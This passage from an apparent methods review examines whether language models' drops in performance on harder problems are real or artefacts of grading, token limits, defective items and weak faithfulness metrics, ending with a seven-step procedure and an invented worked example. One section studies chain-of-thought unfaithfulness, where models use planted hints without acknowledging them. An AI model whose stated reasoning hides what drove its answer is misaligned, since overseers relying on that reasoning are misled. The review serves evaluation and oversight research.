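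A related metric, which hides the chain instead, ranked two models in the wrong order. According to four language-model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged influential hints in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Gradient-based metrics, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt or the chain, ranked the models correctly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a useless metric would rank two models correctly half the time. The judges' verdicts also depend on what they count as an acknowledgement.

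### Planting cases at each level

Without an answer key, an evaluator can create cases where the influence on the answer is known and check whether a metric detects it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this by editing facts in models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they changed one version of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions answer no, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other. A good metric should give the higher score to the explanation that matches the version under test, which random guessing would do half the time.

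One metric replaces the chain of thought with dots and measures the change in the answer's probability. On simple facts, it picked the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma-2-9B. On multi-step questions, it was close to chance for both models (52% and 47%), and no other metric significantly beat chance either. With 200 pairs, a metric needed about 57% accuracy to significantly beat chance, so the test could have missed a slight ability, but sample size alone can't explain the drop from 82% to 52%.

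Angdembay and colleagues found a similar loss of sensitivity using human labels. They report the chance that a metric ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspect than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the model's answer was right, the better automatic metrics reached 0.63 to 0.67, and a language-model judge reached 0.83. When the answer was wrong, no automatic metric was detectably better than guessing, and the judge fell to 0.68. Models answer hard questions wrong more often, so these metrics probably work worse on hard sets.

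If a metric is less sensitive on hard questions, it can hide a decline in faithfulness. Suppose 40% of chains are unfaithful at both difficulty levels, and the metric wrongly flags 10% of faithful chains. If it catches 80% of unfaithful chains on easy questions but only 50% on hard ones, it will flag 38% of all easy chains and 26% of all hard ones, so the model will seem *more* faithful on hard questions. Planted cases at each level provide the detection and false-alarm rates needed to correct this with the formula used for language-model graders. In the terms used for MMLU, the aim is to check measurement invariance across difficulty.

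The check needs enough planted unfaithful chains at each level to compare detection rates. With 200 per level and a detection rate of around 80%, the difference between two levels has a 95% interval of about plus or minus eight points. The evaluator also needs faithful chains at each level to measure false alarms.

The planted hint must actually influence the model's answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses only hints that point to wrong options, so that a model can't reach the hinted option by solving the question correctly. On hard questions it may still choose that option by chance, so the evaluator should run each question several times with and without the hint. The hint should also have the same form at every difficulty level. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models often acknowledged fewer than 10% of correct hints stated plainly, but more than 80% of those written as equations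 with two or four operators. Using harder hints on harder questions would therefore change the score even if question difficulty had no effect.

A chain that never mentions the hint isn't automatically a planted unfaithful case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a hint that led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The chain contains the reasoning the hint produced without naming the hint.

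Planted cases may also differ from natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer, then trained a detector on the models' internal activations. The detector easily identified the resulting chains of thought but did not reliably identify those that people had labelled unfaithful. Detectors trained on cases of unacknowledged hints did somewhat better, though the results varied with the model and the source of the questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that existing validation tests are tied to particular tasks. A metric that passes on arithmetic therefore still needs checking on legal questions.

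### When several metrics agree

A decline that appears on several validated metrics is better evidence than a decline on one, provided the metrics don't share a weakness. Three metrics that all work by corrupting or deleting steps would all show a decline if later steps were merely redundant. Measuring the variance between them, as a generalizability study does for graders, wouldn't expose the shared error.

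Angdembay and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in a standard metric that scores a chain as more faithful if removing a step changes the answer's probability more. When the answer was right, the metric tended to rank faithful chains below unfaithful ones, perhaps because a model that can really solve the problem can fill in the missing step. Other metrics based on removing steps could easily share this weakness, especially on easy problems.

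Faithfulness metrics also agree less often than their shared name suggests. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on one metric and checked whether scores on the others improved. Among four metrics that corrupt the chain, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one data set and 51 of 72 on the other. They conclude that the metrics measure related but distinct properties.

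An evaluator could therefore combine a hint test scored by two classifiers, a corruption test that keeps the later steps, and a gradient measure. If all three scores are lower on hard questions than on easy ones after correction for their detection rates, a measurement artefact is unlikely to explain the drop. If only the hint test score is lower, the evaluator can report that models acknowledge hints less often on hard questions, but not that faithfulness in general has declined.

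## The cases compared, and a procedure for new ones

| Case | What fell | Main artefact or rival explanation | Check that exposed it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | Patients' scores relative to controls' on harder tasks | Some tasks turn the same difference in ability into a larger gap in scores | Matching tasks on difficulty and reliability | A larger deficit on one long distractor test |
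| Summer learning | Poorer pupils' scores relative to other pupils' over the summer | A scale that spread with age, and a new test form each autumn | Rescaling, and adaptive tests with a single pool of items | Little or no learning in summer; the size of any loss depends on the test |
| Apple's puzzles | Accuracy, down to zero on large puzzles | Impossible puzzles and answers longer than the token limit | Solvability proofs, token counts, position of the first wrong move | Illegal moves on smaller, solvable puzzles |
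| Long chains | Share of tasks completed without a mistake | Small errors compound under all-or-nothing scoring | Scoring the same steps in short and long tasks | Lower accuracy on the same steps in longer tasks, for two small models |
| METR's time horizon | Success on tasks that take people longer | Few long tasks, most with estimated times | Standard errors at the model's own level, refitting the curve | A real fall, but no evidence on whether it is excessive |
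| MMLU | Strong models' scores on deeper questions | Guessing hides the losses of weak models | Simulated answers with guessing and no extra effect of depth on strong models | A small extra loss for strong models, possibly due to weaker items |
| Answer keys | Scores on the hardest questions | Wrong keys and faulty tests | Expert review, unusual answer patterns | Many sound questions that models still fail |
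| Graders and runs | Scores and consistency on hard items | Grading errors that change with difficulty | Human grades and G studies at each level | Less consistent answers from the models themselves |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | How often models acknowledge a hint on harder questions | Chance switches, strict classifiers, insensitive metrics | Planted cases, several classifiers | Unresolved |

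Random error alone explains none of these falls. It mostly made results imprecise, as with METR's few long tasks. The misleading part of a fall usually came from something else that changed with difficulty, such as the test form, the length of the answer or the quality of the answer key.

The same curve can also show artefacts at some difficulty levels and real failures at others, as in Apple's study. An evaluator who finds a defect at the hardest level should check the easier levels before dismissing the whole decline as an artefact.

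Two unrelated artefacts can make strong models look especially bad at hard questions. Guessing hides weak models' losses, and wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores more. A claim that better models decline faster therefore needs to be checked for both.

The first two cases and MMLU concern a gap between groups, while the others mostly concern how far one system's score falls. This affects which errors matter. In the summer-learning studies, an error in a test form's difficulty could shift the averages, while a change in its discrimination could widen the gaps.

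Language models are easier to retest than people, who may remember the questions. An evaluator can give a model the same problem again in a fresh conversation, with a higher limit or more steps. Zhao's paired arithmetic chains relied on this and provide the clearest evidence of excess decline in any of the nine cases.

The procedure below starts with errors that can make a correct answer count as wrong, because they distort every later calculation.

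### Step 1: remove defective items and code cut-off answers separately

Reviewers should check a random sample of items at every level, not just the ones that models fail, without seeing the models' answers. They won't always reach a verdict. Zhai and colleagues report that among the Humanity's Last Exam questions that failed the first check, about 37% of the maths answers were wrong, while most of the physics and engineering answers stayed undecided. An evaluator can report the score with and without the undecided items.

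A cut-off answer is neither right nor wrong. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives three attempts by one model at the same number-theory problem. One was correct after 1,478 tokens, one was wrong after 3,032, and in the third the model was still calculating when it hit the 4,096-token limit.

Leaving out unfinished answers usually makes the score too high. In a test on school maths problems with a 512-token limit, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that 99.0% of finished answers were correct, compared with 31.8% of cut-off ones. Counting unfinished answers as failures can be just as misleading. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of cut-off answers from 59.2% to 3.0% and increased accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%.

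Jiang and colleagues' statistical model uses the unfinished answers to estimate the chance of success at any limit up to the one in the test. It can't estimate it beyond that limit, so the evaluator still needs a rerun. In *CleanScore* (2026), a rerun is adequate if at most 1% of answers are still cut off, while Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, recommend less than 5%. Either threshold should apply to each difficulty level separately, because a low average can hide many cut-offs on the hardest items.

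Sometimes rerunning with a higher token limit changes little. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, which reduced the share of responses cut off from 9.6% to 3.2%. The set of problems selected for their difficulty changed no more than it did between two runs at the same limit.

This step finds failures that the test created. It doesn't explain the failures that are left.

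### Step 2: measure grader error at each level

An evaluator who scores answers with a reliable key or program can skip this step. Otherwise, people need to grade a random sample of answers at each difficulty level so the evaluator can correct the scores with the formula Lee and colleagues apply to language-model graders.

Calibration from one test may not carry over to another. Garg and Sagtani compared a language-model grader with the answer keys for two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the grader's scores were 11 points too low for the smallest of four Gemma 4 models and 24 points too low for the largest. On a medical exam, its scores for the largest model were 5.5 points too high. About 65% of the MMLU answers had hit the length limit, and the grader often marked these down even when the model had already found the answer. Some of the apparent grading error therefore came from answers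 being cut off, which is a good reason to do step 1 first.

The correction also needs enough human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For its film data, it had only three labelled examples of titles not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected scores were negative.

Human grades can't reveal a bias that the human graders share.

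### Step 3: state the baseline

For separate questions, the baseline is the score expected if ability stays constant, calculated using difficulty estimates that don't come from the models under test. For chains of steps where one error fails the task, the baseline is the score expected if per-step accuracy stays constant.

Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the baseline before running the long tasks. They would call a result robust only if the gap has the same sign under every reasonable baseline. They also advise against using difficulty levels where the predicted score is close to zero, because a model that fails everything there has done about as well as predicted.

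A score below the baseline shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one.

### Step 4: compute standard errors at each level

The standard error of a success rate p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√I(θ), as in the METR case. The baseline also has a standard error, which evaluators easily forget.

With 200 items and a success rate of 50%, two standard errors are about 7 points. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) point this out in *Auditing the Audit* about their own study, which used a threshold of 2 points.

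The calculation shows whether the test could have detected a gap of the size in question, but it doesn't detect bias. It also overstates precision if many items are variants of one another.

### Step 5: test invariance with anchors or matched templates

An evaluator with many models can test the deep items for differential item functioning (DIF) against trusted shallow anchors, but matched templates are the better choice when there are only a few models. Neither method identifies the cause of a difference.

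The size of a violation matters as well as its statistical significance. On MMLU, Paquin and Jain found that a statistical model with separate abilities for STEM and other subjects predicted answers better than one with a single ability. But the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so for most purposes they are nearly the same.

### Step 6: run a G study at each level

A small pilot can show where extra testing would help. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends varying the factors that will vary in real use, such as graders and prompt wording. On a safety benchmark, differences between graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. On MMLU, which has an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about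 80%. Extra money should therefore go to graders for the safety benchmark and to questions for MMLU.

On the safety benchmark, Messing estimates that three graders and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Published comparisons often ignore this error. Anand collected 60 improvements reported in papers that used language-model graders. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, smaller than the detectable difference on each of the study's four item sets.

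A G study measures disagreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't replace the human grades from step 2.

### Step 7: lengthen the same problem and compare the shared steps

The evaluator scores only the steps that the short and long versions of a problem share, as in Zhao's experiments. A lower score on those steps in the long version is direct evidence of excess decline and needs no baseline.

The method requires steps that the evaluator can check one by one, which is easy in arithmetic and hard in an essay. To find the cause, the evaluator needs further experiments that control one feature at a time. Peng and colleagues cite a software benchmark where agents sometimes condensed their own history partway through a task. None of the 71 runs with condensed histories passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have caused the failures, or agents may have condensed mainly in long runs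 that were already failing.

### What to do first on a small budget

The first step is to read 30 randomly chosen failures from the hardest level. If a tenth of all failures there are artefacts, the sample has a 96% chance of containing at least one. The next step is to rerun any cut-off answers with a higher limit. Steps 3 and 4 follow, and they need only arithmetic once the scores and difficulties are available. If the standard error is larger than the unexplained gap, further analysis of the same data will not settle the question.

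Which evidence to collect next depends on the task. If the task has checkable steps, paired problems are usually the most informative for the effort. If a language model grades the answers, the first priority is to collect human grades at the easiest and hardest levels. Anchor tests and full G studies can wait, because they need many unrelated models or several graders.

A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues changed the style of the answer labels in two benchmarks to see whether this affected scores. The scoring program built its own prompts and ignored the new style on every question, so the scores could not have changed. A later fix to their code introduced another bug that made some differences exactly zero. Before trusting a finding of "no artefact", an evaluator can deliberately add one, for example by cutting some correct answers short, and confirm that the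 check detects it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives a model 200 arithmetic problems with 5 steps and 200 with 20 steps, and marks the final answers against a key. The model solves 160 of the short problems (80%) and 50 of the long ones (25%), a drop of 55 percentage points.

The short problems have no defects or cut-off answers. Reviewers find 20 defective problems among the long ones, and the answers to all 20 had been marked wrong. The length limit cut off another 30 answers, and a rerun with a higher limit gets 12 of them right. The corrected score is 62 out of 180, or 34.4%.

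A 20-step problem is as long as four 5-step problems, so constant per-step accuracy predicts 0.8⁴, or 41%. The fall then divides as follows:

| Part of the fall | Scores | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding at constant per-step accuracy | 80% to 41% | 39 |
| Unresolved | 41% to 34.4% | 6.6 |
| Defective items and cut-off answers | 34.4% to 25% | 9.4 |

The standard error is 3.5 points for the corrected score and 2.8 points for the 80% score on short problems. Raising the 80% to the fourth power multiplies its error by 4 × 0.8³, or about 2, to give 5.8 points. The standard error of the unresolved part is therefore √(3.5² + 5.8²), or about 6.8 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 20, which includes zero, so the evaluator has neither shown nor ruled out an excess decline.

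A gap of 6.6 points would reach the 5% significance threshold only if the standard error were about half as large, which would take about 800 items per level. Even then, a true gap of that size would reach the threshold only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,700 items per level.

How the fall is split between compounding and the unresolved part also depends on the baseline. Suppose half the problems at each length use addition and half use long division, and the model solves 95% of the short addition problems and 65% of the short division problems, so the average is still 80%. If per-step accuracy stays constant, the expected scores are now 81% on long addition problems and 18% on long division problems, or 50% overall. Compounding then explains only 30 points of the fall, and the unresolved part grows to 15 points with a standard error of 5.8, which is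 significant at the 5% level.

The second baseline is better if the evaluator knows which problems are addition and which are division, because it doesn't assume that the two are equally easy. Peng and colleagues likewise recommend making a prediction for each task before averaging. An evaluator who chose between the two baselines after seeing the scores could reach either conclusion.

Paired problems would avoid that choice. Suppose the evaluator builds 200 new pairs, each with a long problem that begins with the five steps of a short one. In 40 pairs the model gets those steps right only in the short version, and in 20 pairs only in the long version. Accuracy on the shared steps is then 10 points lower in the long version, with a standard error of 3.8. This would be significant evidence of an excess decline, whereas the first test was inconclusive with the same number of problems.
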